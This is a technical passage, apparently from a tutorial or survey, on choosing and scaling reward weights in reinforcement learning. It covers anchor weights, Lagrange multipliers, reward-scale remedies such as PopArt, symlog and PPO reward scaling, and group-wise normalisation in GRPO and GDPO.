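Suppose the designer can run ten trials with the speed weight fixed at 1. If the energy weights are the integers from 1 to 10, the moderate policy is best in three trials, the idle policy in seven and the fast policy in none. If the ten weights are instead spaced by equal factors from 0.1 to 10, the fast policy is best in four trials and the other two in three each. If the right order of magnitude is unknown, the designer can start with 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, then add values where the behaviour changes.

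*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses explicit rules for how far such a search should go. It fixes the reward weight at 1 and tries penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. The upper limit is the largest penalty weight up to which the average return, excluding the penalty, stays above 75% of the return at a penalty weight of zero. Among the weights up to that limit whose return is not clearly worse than at zero, it picks the one with the fewest safety violations. The chosen weight was 0.3 in one task and 1 in another.

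A logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so the designer has to test a weight of zero separately, as that paper does. If a component's weight might need to be negative, the designer also needs a second set of trials for negative values.

Training at every value may be unnecessary if behaviour changes gradually. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) trains a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target, with penalty weights of 1 and 5 on the force at its joints. It then predicts the policies for weights of 2, 3 and 4 without training them. The best of eight prediction methods had an average reward of −6.09 at those weights, and the worst had −6.71. This approach would be risky for the robot with three policies, because training at energy weights of 0.5 and 5 would produce the fast and idle policies, and neither indicates that the moderate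 one exists.

### When the true anchor weight is zero, tiny or negative

Suppose the robot also has a penalty for noise, and the designer's true weights are 0.001 for speed, 1 for energy and 2 for noise. If the speed weight is fixed at 1, the energy and noise weights have to be 1,000 and 2,000, and a search that stops at 100 can't reach them. A wider range would include them, but they would make the whole reward about a thousand times as large, which can disrupt training. If the energy weight is fixed at 1 instead, the speed and noise weights are 0.001 and 2.

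If the true speed weight is zero, no finite setting of the other weights gives the right ratios, but the search may still find the right policy. In the three-policy example, the idle policy is best when only energy counts, and it is also best with a speed weight of 1 and any energy weight above 3.5. However, the speed weight still breaks ties between policies that use equal energy.

Fixing a weight at 1 causes a worse problem when its true value is negative. Suppose the robot carries a tray of full glasses and the designer wants it to move slowly. Multiplying by a positive number can't turn a speed weight of −1 into 1, so a search with the speed weight fixed at 1 covers only rewards that favour speed. The designer has to repeat the search with the speed weight fixed at −1 or use a weight vector of unit length.

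If the best setting lies at the upper end of the range and stays there each time the designer widens it, another component is probably a better anchor. An anchor close to zero also makes the estimates of the other weights very uncertain when someone estimates the weights from observed behaviour.

### Separating the ratios from the overall size

Raising one weight while the anchor stays fixed changes both the ratio between the weights and their total. If the robot's energy weight goes from 1 to 4 and the anchor stays at 1, the total rises from 2 to 5. If the objective includes a fixed temperature, or the algorithm is sensitive to reward size, the designer can't tell which change made the result better or worse.

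Dierkes and colleagues compared two ways of handling this when they tuned Soft Actor-Critic on Ant and Humanoid. In the first, they divided the three raw weights by their sum, multiplied them by the total of the default weights, T, and then multiplied the reward by a separate scale α:

r = αT (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ − w₃r₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃).

T is 2.5 for Ant and 6.35 for Humanoid, and α could range from 0 to 10. In the second, they fixed α at 1, left the weights unnormalised, and widened their ranges so that the upper limits matched. They ran each search five times and retrained the best configuration from each run ten times. The table gives the median scores.

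| Task and what the search tuned | Separate scale | Wider weight ranges | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, weights and algorithm settings | 8199 | 7625 | below 0.001 |
| Ant, weights only | 7927 | 7741 | 0.003 |
| Humanoid, weights and algorithm settings | 6033 | 5846 | 0.88 |
| Humanoid, weights only | 5284 | 5124 | 0.40 |

The version with a separate scale, α, was clearly better on Ant, but the differences on Humanoid were not statistically significant. The separate scale probably helped because changing a weight affected only the ratios and changing α affected only the size, whereas raising any weight in the other version affected both. A smaller search space can't explain the gain, because the version with a separate scale had one more number to tune. That version also still contained a redundancy, since doubling all three raw weights changes nothing.

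The ranges may also have contributed. On Ant, a uniform draw from the wider ranges gives weights that add up to about 26 on average. With a separate scale, the average total is 12.5, which is closer to the default of 2.5. The search over the wider ranges may therefore have used more trials on rewards that were too large.

Neither version fixed a single weight, so the experiment doesn't directly test an anchor, but it does show what an anchor alone could miss. The best Ant configuration had weights of 2.253 for distance, 0.136 for staying healthy and 0.109 for force, with α at 7.44. Relative to distance, these weights are 1, 0.06 and 0.05. A search with the distance weight fixed at 1 could have found the same ratios, but the reward would have been about 17 times smaller. To search over both ratios and scale without redundancy, the designer can fix one weight, normalise the total, and tune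 the n − 1 ratios and one overall scale. This search still has n parameters, so the anchor removes a dimension from the search only if the overall scale doesn't matter or the designer already knows one that works.

Dividing by an anchor also makes it easier to compare the results of different searches. Relative to distance, Humanoid's default weights for distance, health and force are 1, 4 and 0.08. The best configurations that Dierkes and colleagues found had ratios of 1, 0.39 and 0.12 with Soft Actor-Critic, and 1, 0.30 and 0.10 with PPO. In both, the health bonus was about a tenth of its default size relative to distance, although each comparison rests on a single configuration.

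The best ratios can also depend on the algorithm's settings. Dierkes and colleagues trained the lunar lander with PPO on grids that paired one reward weight with one algorithm setting, with 100 values of each. The best distance weight changed a lot with the algorithm setting, while the best weight on tilting stayed near zero. Booth and colleagues ranked rewards in their grid world by how well agents performed the real task, and the rankings were largely uncorrelated across discounts, learning rates and algorithms. The best ratio found in one training setup may therefore not be the best in another.

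*Timestep Weighting* (2026) gives some support for tuning the ratios first and the overall size second. It trains image generators, and the weights it varies apply to steps of the generation process rather than to rewards. For each of six rewards, it tests seven ways of distributing the weights at five overall scales. The best distribution is the same at every scale for four rewards and changes for the other two. A designer who changes the scale should therefore retest a few neighbouring ratios.

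Searches that move in small steps can also get stuck at local optima, which are settings that no small change improves even though better ones exist elsewhere. In *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) found many local optima when they trained policies for Walker2d, the two-legged walker, under about 100 random settings of three weights. Their method therefore follows the gradient of task performance and restarts from a new setting when progress stalls.

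Some of those local optima may come from how Xie and colleagues plotted their results. Three weights have only two independent ratios, which could be plotted directly on a two-axis map. The researchers instead projected the three raw weights onto two axes, so differences in overall size and random variation in training could both have added bumps to the map. Their method also lets the weights depend on the state. A designer then can't safely divide the weights in each state by that state's anchor weight, because this scales the reward differently in different states and can change the optimal policy.

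Some automated methods set the weights without fixing one of them. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write reward components and suggest their weights. It then combines those suggestions with a score based on the correlation between each component's reward and task performance during training. Multiplying a component's values by ten doesn't change this correlation, so the score doesn't correct for units, and a component with large values can still dominate.

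### Lagrange multipliers as learned weights

Sometimes a designer knows the limit on a cost but not the weight that would enforce it. Take again the robot that maximises speed with an average energy use of at most 3. *Lagrangian methods* replace this problem with the objective

speed − λ (energy − 3),

where λ is a non-negative number called the *Lagrange multiplier*. Speed keeps a weight of 1, and λ is an energy weight that the algorithm learns. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, give the usual update,

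new λ = max(0, λ + K (cost − limit)),

where K sets the size of each step.

Suppose λ starts at 0, K is 0.1, and the robot always switches to the best policy for the current λ. It begins with the fast policy, which uses 6 units of energy, so λ rises to 0.3, 0.6 and then 0.9. The moderate policy is now better and uses only 2 units, so λ falls to 0.8 and then 0.7. At 0.7 the fast policy is best again, and λ rises to 1.0. From then on, λ cycles through 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, on either side of the tie at 0.75. The robot uses the fast policy a quarter of the time, which is the best mixture under this limit.

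When Stooke and colleagues used this update, the cost oscillated slowly or overshot its limit in most of their simulated robot tasks. They reduced the oscillations by also making λ respond to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost was rising.

If λ is fixed, the limit no longer affects the policy. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this by expanding the objective. In the robot's case it becomes

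speed − λ × energy + 3λ.

The last term is the same for every policy, which leaves a weighted sum in which the weight on speed is fixed. A constant λ therefore enforces the limit only if it has the right value. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress how much the balance between return and cost depends on the choice of λ.

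*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that samples several responses from a language model and selects the one with the highest helpfulness minus λ times harmfulness. Average harmfulness exceeded the limit when λ was too small, while too large a λ kept it within the limit but made the responses less helpful than they needed to be. Because the method only selects among finished responses, multiplying the whole score by a positive number would not change which one it selects.

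In training, a growing λ also makes the policy updates larger. The weights on reward and cost are 1 and λ, so their total rises from 1 to 10 as λ goes from 0 to 9. Stooke and colleagues keep the step size more consistent by dividing the objective by 1 + λ. Writing J for the expected return and J_C for the expected cost,

(J − λJ_C) / (1 + λ) = (1 − u)J − uJ_C, where u = λ/(1 + λ).

For a given λ, dividing by 1 + λ is positive scaling, so the optimal policy stays the same. The sizes of the two weights now sum to one. They are about 0.57 and 0.43 at λ = 0.75, and 0.1 and 0.9 at λ = 9. Stooke and colleagues used the division in all their experiments, including those with the standard method, so their results don't show how much it helps.

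The best λ still depends on the units of the reward. If the robot's speed reward becomes ten times as large, the fast and moderate policies tie at λ = 7.5. If K stays at 0.1, λ would take 25 updates to reach 7.5 from zero, whereas it took three to pass 0.75. To keep the same learning behaviour, the designer has to multiply both K and the starting value of λ by ten.

Stooke and colleagues correct for reward scale automatically. They multiply the cost's contribution to each update by the ratio between the sizes of the reward and cost gradients, so that both contribute equally when λ is 1. They tested this in a simulated navigation task with rewards a tenth and ten times their original size. Learning was almost identical at every size with the correction, but very different without it. The changing ratio would distort weights that a designer had chosen to set the trade-off between reward and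 cost, but here the cost limit defines the objective and λ can adjust.

Methods with several constraints can fix one weight or let all of them vary. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a version for language models that fixes the main objective's weight at 1 and starts the multipliers for the others at zero. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) instead uses a softmax to turn the multipliers into weights that sum to one, so raising one weight lowers the others. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a constraint that the model already meets easily still has some influence on training, whereas its multiplier can fall to zero if the main objective's weight is fixed and the multipliers use the max(0, …) update.

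## How the overall size of the reward affects learning

Fixing one weight at 1 also sets the overall size of the reward, usually at a value that nobody chose. Even when this size doesn't change which policies are optimal, it can determine whether training comes close to one, because many numbers in a learning algorithm, such as its step size and initial predictions, don't scale with the reward.

### Multiplying every reward by 100

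Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms train a *value network*, or critic, which is a neural network that predicts the return from each state. The training target for a state is usually the next reward plus the discounted prediction for the state that follows. The gap between the target and the current prediction is the *temporal-difference error*:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

If a designer multiplies every reward by 100, the true values grow 100-fold. If a network's predictions grew in proportion, its errors would be 100 times as large and its squared errors 10,000 times as large. *POISE* (2026), which presents a method for training smoother controllers, proves that multiplying the rewards and predictions by any positive factor c multiplies the squared-error loss by c². *POISE* also notes that this result applies only to the loss and does not mean that training follows a scaled-up version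 of the same path.

One reason is that scaling the reward doesn't change the network's initial predictions. Suppose a state is worth 5 and the untrained network predicts 0.1, which is 2% of the target. If rewards are multiplied by 100, the state is worth 500 but the prediction is still 0.1, or 0.02% of the target. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *ANS*, use this to explain why scaling the reward differs from changing the learning rate. A higher learning rate makes every update larger, but a larger target can also change an update's direction. If the network predicts 2 for a state worth 1, the update lowers the prediction. With rewards ten times as large, the state is worth 10 and the update raises it.

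Wu and colleagues trained simulated robots at several reward scales, using two algorithms that learn a policy and a value network together. They divided the value network's estimates by the scale before passing them to the policy, so any difference had to start in the value network. When they halved the rewards on Walker2d, one algorithm never reached a satisfactory policy. Scales of 5 or 10 usually did no harm and sometimes helped. They argue that small rewards hurt learning because they leave more of the network's units stuck at an output of zero, where the units stop learning. This can't fully explain the effect, because networks built from units that don't get stuck were also sensitive to the scale.

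### Plain gradient descent and Adam

Plain gradient descent changes each weight in the network by the step size times the gradient. A tiny network shows what large targets do to it. Let its prediction be the product of two weights, w and u, which both start at 1, and let the step size be 0.1. Each update is then

change in w = 0.1 × error × u, and change in u = 0.1 × error × w.

With a target of 2, the prediction rises from 1 to 1.21 and then 1.41, on its way to 2. With a target of 200, the first error is 199, so both weights jump to 20.9 and the prediction to 437. The next update takes the prediction to about 225,000, and training has failed. With a step size of 0.001, the prediction would have risen steadily to 200.

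van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, give the general pattern. Updates to the last layer of a network grow in proportion to the targets, which is appropriate, since larger predictions need larger weights there. Updates to the earlier layers contain the error multiplied by the last layer's weights. Once those weights have grown to match the targets, both factors are 100 times as large and the updates are 10,000 times as large, although the earlier layers had no need to change more than before.

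In the basic policy gradient method, each action's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its advantage, so multiplying every reward by 100 makes the gradient 100 times as large. PPO usually standardises advantages, which removes this factor from the policy's gradient, but the value network's targets are still 100 times as large.

Adam, the most common optimiser in this field, mostly cancels the size of the gradient. It changes each weight by

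α m / (√v + ε),

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant. Multiplying every gradient by 100 multiplies both m and √v by 100, so the ratio barely changes unless √v is close to ε. Suppose ε is 0.001 and a gradient stays at 0.001. The weight then moves at half of Adam's full speed. With gradients 100 times as large it moves at 99% of full speed, and with gradients a hundredth of the size it moves at 1%.

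Adam does not shorten the distance that the predictions have to travel. At a learning rate of 0.01, a single weight needs about 500 steps to go from 0 to 5 and about 50,000 to go from 0 to 500. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar delay in the Atari game Skiing, which gives a large negative reward at every step. The value network started near zero and could take 500 million frames to get the average value right. Starting the last layer's bias at a suitable value removed that delay, and the agent's score improved sooner.

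### Gradient clipping, Huber loss and shared networks

Many implementations limit the length of the gradient, treating the gradients of all the weights as one vector. According to *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), the standard PPO code shrinks this vector, which covers both the policy and the value network, to a length of 0.5 whenever it is longer. Suppose the policy's part has a length of 0.3 and the value network's part 0.4, so the total is 0.5. If larger rewards raise the value network's part to 40, the code multiplies everything, including the policy's part, by about 0.0125. Adam would undo a constant shrinkage, but this one varies with the value error, so the batches with the smallest value errors have the most influence on the policy.

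A *Huber loss* squares small errors but grows only linearly beyond a threshold, often 1. This protects the network from huge updates, but it can change what the network learns. Suppose an action returns 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. All errors are below the threshold, so the prediction settles at the mean, 0.4. If the rewards are 100 times as large and the threshold stays at 1, it settles where

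0.6 × prediction = 0.4 × 1,

which is about 0.67, when the true mean is 40. An action with a certain return of 30 now looks far better than this one, although it is worse. A designer who scales the rewards therefore has to scale the threshold too.

Policies and value functions often share the early layers of a network, and training then minimises

policy loss + k × value loss.

With standardised advantages, multiplying the rewards by 100 doesn't change the policy loss but multiplies the value loss by up to 10,000. The shared layers are then trained almost entirely to predict values, unless the designer divides k by 10,000. Adam can't restore the balance, because it receives only the sum of the two gradients for each shared weight. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same risk when one value network learns several rewards at once, because the largest reward can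 dominate. In its experiments, most rewards stayed close in size to the original one, and no extra instability appeared.

The reward scale can also change the relative influence of other terms in the value loss. This happens in PAVE, which uses a penalty with a fixed margin. *POISE*, a later method, adds a smoothness penalty that grows by a factor of c² when rewards are multiplied by c, as the squared error does, so the penalty's relative influence doesn't depend on the reward scale.

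### Reward clipping and PopArt

The best-known early remedy is reward clipping, used by Deep Q-Network (DQN), a 2015 program that learned a varied set of Atari games with the same settings. DQN clips every reward to lie between −1 and 1. Rewards of 1 and 100 both become 1, so clipping is not positive scaling. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100, but both become 1, so the agent maximises the number of rewards rather than their sum. Clipping can also remove the effect of one term in a weighted sum. If speed adds 3 to a step's reward and energy subtracts 1, the total of 2 is clipped to 1, the same as without the energy penalty.

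To avoid clipping, van Hasselt and colleagues devised PopArt, which leaves the rewards alone and rescales the value network's targets. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets. The last layer produces a normalised output g, and the prediction is σg + μ. When a new target arrives, the algorithm updates μ and σ. That alone would change the prediction for every state, so the algorithm also changes the last layer's weights W and bias b to compensate:

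W_new = (σ / σ_new) W

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new) / σ_new.

For example, with σ = 10 and μ = 5, an output of 2 gives a prediction of 25. If σ rises to 20 and μ to 15, the adjusted layer produces 0.5, and the prediction is still 25. The algorithm takes a gradient step on the normalised error only after this adjustment.

PopArt divides the value errors by a positive number without changing the objective. It also subtracts a mean from the targets and adds it back in the prediction, which avoids the problems caused by subtracting a mean from every step's reward.

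When targets are rescaled, adjusting the last layer to compensate matters most after a rare, large target. In one test, a network learned to convert binary digits into numbers up to 1,023, except that every thousandth number was 65,535. Rescaling the targets without adjusting the last layer led to high errors on the ordinary numbers after each 65,535. PopArt, which makes the adjustment, largely avoided these errors.

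van Hasselt and colleagues then trained an improved version of DQN on 57 Atari games. With raw rewards, the typical gradient length varied by more than six orders of magnitude between games, so no single step size could suit them all. Clipping reduced the variation to almost four orders of magnitude and PopArt to less than two. PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, and its median advantage was only 0.4%. In Ms. Pac-Man it learned to hunt ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot it learned to shoot the valuable mothership and scored less, because the agent's discount made it short-sighted and the clipped agent's habit of shooting everything earned more in the long run. Clipping does well on Atari partly because counting rewards happens to suit many of the games.

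### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues divide the temporal-difference errors by a number σ, where

σ² = Var(r) + Var(γ) E[G²].

Here G is the return from each step, and the discount γ varies because it drops to zero at the end of an episode. Suppose that every step earns 1, episodes last 100 steps, and γ is 1 on every step but the last. The standard deviation of the rewards is then zero, so we can't divide by it. But Var(γ) is 0.0099 and E[G²] is about 3,380, so σ is about 5.8.

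This scales the errors by a positive factor. Multiplying the rewards by 100 also multiplies σ by 100. In a simple algorithm with a squared error and plain gradient descent, it hardly matters whether the designer rescales rewards, errors or gradients. It does matter with a Huber loss, gradient clipping or Adam, so Schaul and colleagues rescaled the errors, the earliest point where they could do so and keep the predictions in their original units. The drawback is that the last layer still has to grow with the rewards.

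Return-based scaling estimates its divisor, σ, from all the data the agent has ever seen. In the Atari game Asterix, the score counter resets at a million, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. PopArt, which tracked recent targets, repeatedly collapsed after such events, while return-based scaling stayed stable. If the divisor is instead the spread of recent errors, it shrinks as the predictions improve and magnifies the remaining noise.

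On 57 Atari games, with one run per game, return-based scaling made no meaningful difference to an agent with a single value function. Schaul and colleagues attribute this to Adam already handling the scale. They then gave the agent ten value functions that shared most of one network, one for each combination of five discounts with clipped or raw rewards. Scaling each value function separately greatly improved performance, while without scaling, the agent with ten did little better than the agent with one. This fits Adam's update rule, which cancels the size of a single loss but not the relative sizes of several losses that share weights.

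### Dividing by a running spread of returns in PPO

The standard PPO code rescales the rewards themselves. At each step it updates a discounted sum of the rewards so far,

R ← γR + r,

and divides the reward by the standard deviation of all the values that R has taken. It does not subtract a mean. At any moment this is positive scaling, with one divisor for all components. The divisor drifts during training, so the same behaviour can earn different rewards early and late. The code then clips the result, usually to between −5 and 5 or −10 and 10, and the clipping is not positive scaling.

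With this code, reward weights of (1, 1) and (100, 100) give almost the same training run, because the divisor cancels the factor of 100. The designer can fix one weight without worrying about the overall size of the reward.

Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of reward scaling and three other code details. They used five random seeds and several learning rates on two simulated robots, Humanoid and Walker2d. Reward scaling and two of the other details had a significant effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest rewards.

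*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that multiplying the rewards by a suitable constant worked just as well as the running division. Scaling more than doubled the average reward on the Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper robots. This is strong evidence that a change with no effect on the optimal policies can have a large effect on learning. The paper suggests that scaling helps by bringing the rewards closer to the size of the untrained network's predictions, because otherwise the rewards dominate the first advantage estimates. The distribution of early advantages changed most on the same three robots, but the paper calls for more work to confirm this explanation.

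### DreamerV3's transformations

DreamerV3 is a program that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined runs. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, used a single configuration for more than 150 tasks, so it had to cope with very different rewards. One of its tools is the symmetric logarithm, or symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1).

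The symlog function leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged and compresses large ones, so targets of 5 and 500 become 1.8 and 6.2. The program then applies the inverse function to convert the network's output back to the original units.

Unlike positive scaling, symlog can distort values when used with a squared error. If a return is 0 or 100 with equal probability, the transformed targets are 0 and 4.62. The network learns their average, 2.31, which converts back to about 9, although the true average is 50. DreamerV3 therefore uses a different loss for returns and rewards. The network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of numbers that are spaced further and further apart, and its prediction is their weighted average. Training represents each target as a mixture of the two nearest numbers. If those are 4 and 8, a target of 5 puts 75% of the probability on 4 and 25% on 8. These mixtures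 preserve averages, so the prediction in the example above would be 50. The size of the gradient depends on the probabilities, not on the numbers they are assigned to.

When training the policy, DreamerV3 divides the advantages by a running average of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns. It never divides by less than 1, since that would magnify noise when rewards are rare. When the gap is above 1, this positive scaling adapts to the size of the reward, so a fixed entropy bonus keeps the same relative influence. When the gap is smaller, the reward's original scale still matters. For example, if the returns have a gap of 0.5 and the designer multiplies the rewards by 100, the gap after division rises from 0.5 to 1.

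Hafner and colleagues removed individual techniques on 14 tasks. Removing a penalty used to train the environment model had the largest effect, followed by removing return normalisation and then the special loss for rewards and returns.

### Testing the remedies in PPO

*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) added these methods to PPO and tested them on 57 Atari games, whose highest possible scores range from 10 points to 89 million, and on 35 control tasks, whose returns always lie between 0 and 1,000. Without reward clipping, the methods recovered most of the performance that PPO has with clipping, and symlog contributed by far the most. They made little difference when clipping was used, and they made PPO worse on the control tasks, where the scale of the reward wasn't a problem. The loss based on fixed numbers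 generally hurt PPO, perhaps partly because each group of tasks had to share one range of numbers.

In the largest experiment, described in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) tested whether normalisation makes PPO easier to tune. They compared plain PPO with six normalised versions on five simulated robots. For each version, they tried 625 combinations of four settings: the two learning rates, the entropy coefficient, and a parameter that controls how the algorithm estimates returns. They ran each combination 200 times on each robot, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs.

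*Sensitivity* here is the average score when each robot uses its own best settings, minus the average score when all robots share the single best combination of settings. Suppose one combination scores 0.9 on the first robot and 0.5 on the second, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. Tuning each robot separately gives an average of 0.9, and the best shared combination, the second, gives 0.75, so the sensitivity is 0.15.

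All three ways of normalising advantages raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity. When PPO standardised the advantages within each small batch, the score rose by more than the sensitivity did, so the best single combination improved too. With both versions of DreamerV3's percentile method, sensitivity rose by more than the score, so the best single combination did worse than in plain PPO. Applying symlog to the value targets lowered the tuned score.

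These results count against the common belief that normalisation reduces the need for tuning, but their scope is limited. The five robots are similar, and Adkins and colleagues suggest that the robots' rewards may not differ enough in size for symlog to help. The experiment also doesn't test PPO's reward scaling, which they switched off throughout.

More recent algorithms tend to include several of these remedies. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scales rewards using running statistics and, like DreamerV3, replaces the squared error with a loss over a fixed set of values. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* could train that algorithm on several rewards at once without further stabilisation.

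Older algorithms remain sensitive to the overall size of the reward. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trains an improved DQN to adjust a search algorithm while it runs. It divides the reward by the size of the search problem, which for any one problem size means scaling by a positive constant. At size 100, a measure of how often training found good policies rose from 0.05 to 0.29, but the policies later deteriorated. On larger problems, the scaled reward did poorly.

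### Training at three scales

To test whether the overall size of the reward matters in a particular set-up, a designer can train with the whole reward multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Any temperature, KL coefficient or bonus added outside the reward has to be multiplied by the same factor, or the objective changes too. Everything else, including the learning rate and the random seeds, stays the same. Each scale needs several seeds, because a difference between scales means little if it is no larger than the difference between seeds.

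The designer should first divide each run's logged values and returns by its reward scale (0.1, 1 or 10), then compare the runs on measures that don't include the scale.

| What to log | What a difference between scales suggests |
|---|---|
| Task score and each component's unweighted return | The overall size affects learning |
| Predicted values and actual returns, both divided by the scale | The value network starts too far from its targets, or its steps are the wrong size |
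| Advantages before standardisation, divided by the scale | Raw rewards or poor early predictions dominate the estimates |
| Policy and value gradients, separately and before clipping | If only the value gradient grows, it may crowd out the policy in shared layers or under a joint limit |
| Share of rewards, errors and gradients that the code clips | A fixed threshold is changing the objective or the updates |
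| Size of the weight changes after Adam | Small gradients are close to ε |
| Randomness of the policy | A temperature or bonus did not grow with the reward |

If the task scores match, the designer can fix one weight at 1 and ignore the overall size within that range. If one scale is clearly better, the designer can keep it or tune the scale as a separate setting, as Dierkes and colleagues did. With a running divisor switched on, all three runs should be nearly the same. A clear difference then suggests a cause that the divisor can't correct, such as a clip that the code applies before dividing.

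All three rewards have the same optimal policies, so the designer can't tell from a difference between the three runs whether the ratios are right. Runs that match at one set of ratios may differ at another, so the designer should repeat the test after raising any one weight by a large amount.

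## Normalising rewards before or after adding them in group-based training

Large rewards often disrupt training through the value network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, doesn't have one. For each prompt it samples a group of outputs from the current model, often between 4 and 16, scores them, and compares each score with the others. If the outputs have rewards R₁, …, R_G, the advantage of output i is

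A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative advantages less likely. A designer with several reward components usually multiplies each by its weight, adds them, and standardises the total in this way.

### Which factors cancel

If the designer multiplies every weight by c, the deviation from the mean and the standard deviation both grow by c:

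A_i = c (R_i − mean) / (c × standard deviation + ε).

The factor c cancels as long as ε is negligible compared with the spread, as when ε is 0.0001 and the spread is 0.5. If the weights are so small that the spread is also 0.0001, the advantages are half what they would be without ε. A constant added to every output's reward for a prompt also cancels, because it shifts the mean by the same amount.

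A factor applied to only one reward component doesn't cancel. Suppose a language model gives four answers to a question, and each answer scores 1 or 0 for being correct and 1 or 0 for being short. The table shows the advantages under different weights, with the correctness weight listed first.

| Answer | GRPO at (1, 1) or (10, 10) | GRPO at (1, 0.5) | No division at (1, 1) | No division at (10, 10) |
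|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.41 | 1.34 | 1 | 10 |
| Correct and long | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | −1.41 | −1.34 | −1 | −10 |

Halving the brevity weight breaks the tie between a long correct answer and a short wrong one. The last two columns show Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its advantages grow with the weights, so the KL coefficient has to grow with them. The coefficient doesn't have to grow in GRPO, because the KL penalty is separate from the standardised advantages.

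GRPO cancels the scale of the rewards separately for each prompt. This is stronger than the scale redundancy of the weights, which involves one factor shared by all prompts. Suppose that writing shorter answers gains 0.1 on one prompt and loses 1 on another, and that the model can't shorten its answers on one without shortening them on the other. After GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, the two prompts push the model equally hard in opposite directions. Without the division, the loss of 1 outweighs the gain of 0.1. GRPO therefore preserves the ratios between the weights within each group, but it doesn't necessarily maximise the average weighted sum over all prompts.

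### Two binary rewards and two outputs

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats this cancellation as a fault. In its simplest example, each of two outputs receives two rewards of 0 or 1, so its total is 0, 1 or 2. Totals of (0, 1) give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 when the standard deviation divides by one less than the number of outputs. So do totals of (0, 2) and (1, 2). Doubling (0, 1) gives (0, 2), and adding 1 to each total gives (1, 2), so these are the two cancellations described above, applied within a single group.

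Liu and colleagues argue that this loses information. An output that earns both rewards when its rival earns neither should have a stronger effect on training than one that earns a single reward. Their method, GDPO, standardises each component separately within the group and then adds the results:

A_i = w₁ (r₁,ᵢ − mean of r₁) / s₁ + … + w_K (r_K,ᵢ − mean of r_K) / s_K,

where s_k is the standard deviation of component k in the group. It then standardises these sums across the whole training batch, so that their size doesn't grow with the number of components. Before that last step, an output that wins on one reward has an advantage of 0.71, and one that wins on both has 1.41.

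In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous rewards for image captions. They prove that if the other outputs in a group stay the same, GRPO's advantage for an output depends only on its total reward. A fluent but wrong caption therefore gets the same advantage as an accurate but dull one if their totals are equal.

However, maximising a weighted sum means treating such captions as equally good. Within any one group, GDPO's advantage is also a weighted sum, with effective weights of w_k/s_k, so it too treats some outputs as equal, though a different set. It doesn't always separate outputs with equal totals. Liu and colleagues discuss three outputs whose rewards are (1, 1, 0) on one component and (0, 0, 1) on the other, and write that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages. But the standardised components are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15),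 so with equal weights they add up to zero, as in GRPO.

GRPO discards the size of the differences between outputs, while Dr. GRPO keeps it. In the example with two outputs, Dr. GRPO's advantages are ±0.5 for totals of (0, 1) and ±1 for (0, 2). Liu and colleagues object that in larger groups Dr. GRPO produces only slightly more distinct advantage values than GRPO, and far fewer than GDPO. The number of distinct values is weak evidence of quality, because random noise in a reward would also increase it.

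### Giving each component equal influence

*MO-GRPO*, which also standardises each component separately, measures a component's influence by its correlation with the advantage. Suppose that two independent components have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a variance of 1 + 25 = 26 and a standard deviation of about 5.1. The covariance between a component and the total is that component's own variance, so the correlations are

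1 / (1 × 5.1) ≈ 0.20 and 25 / (5 × 5.1) ≈ 0.98.

Subtracting a mean and dividing by a positive number don't change a correlation, so these figures apply to both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. If the designer standardises each component first, both have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of √2, and each component's correlation with the sum is 1/√2, or about 0.71. These values are for very large groups. In a group of four or eight outputs, the measured spreads and correlations vary by chance.

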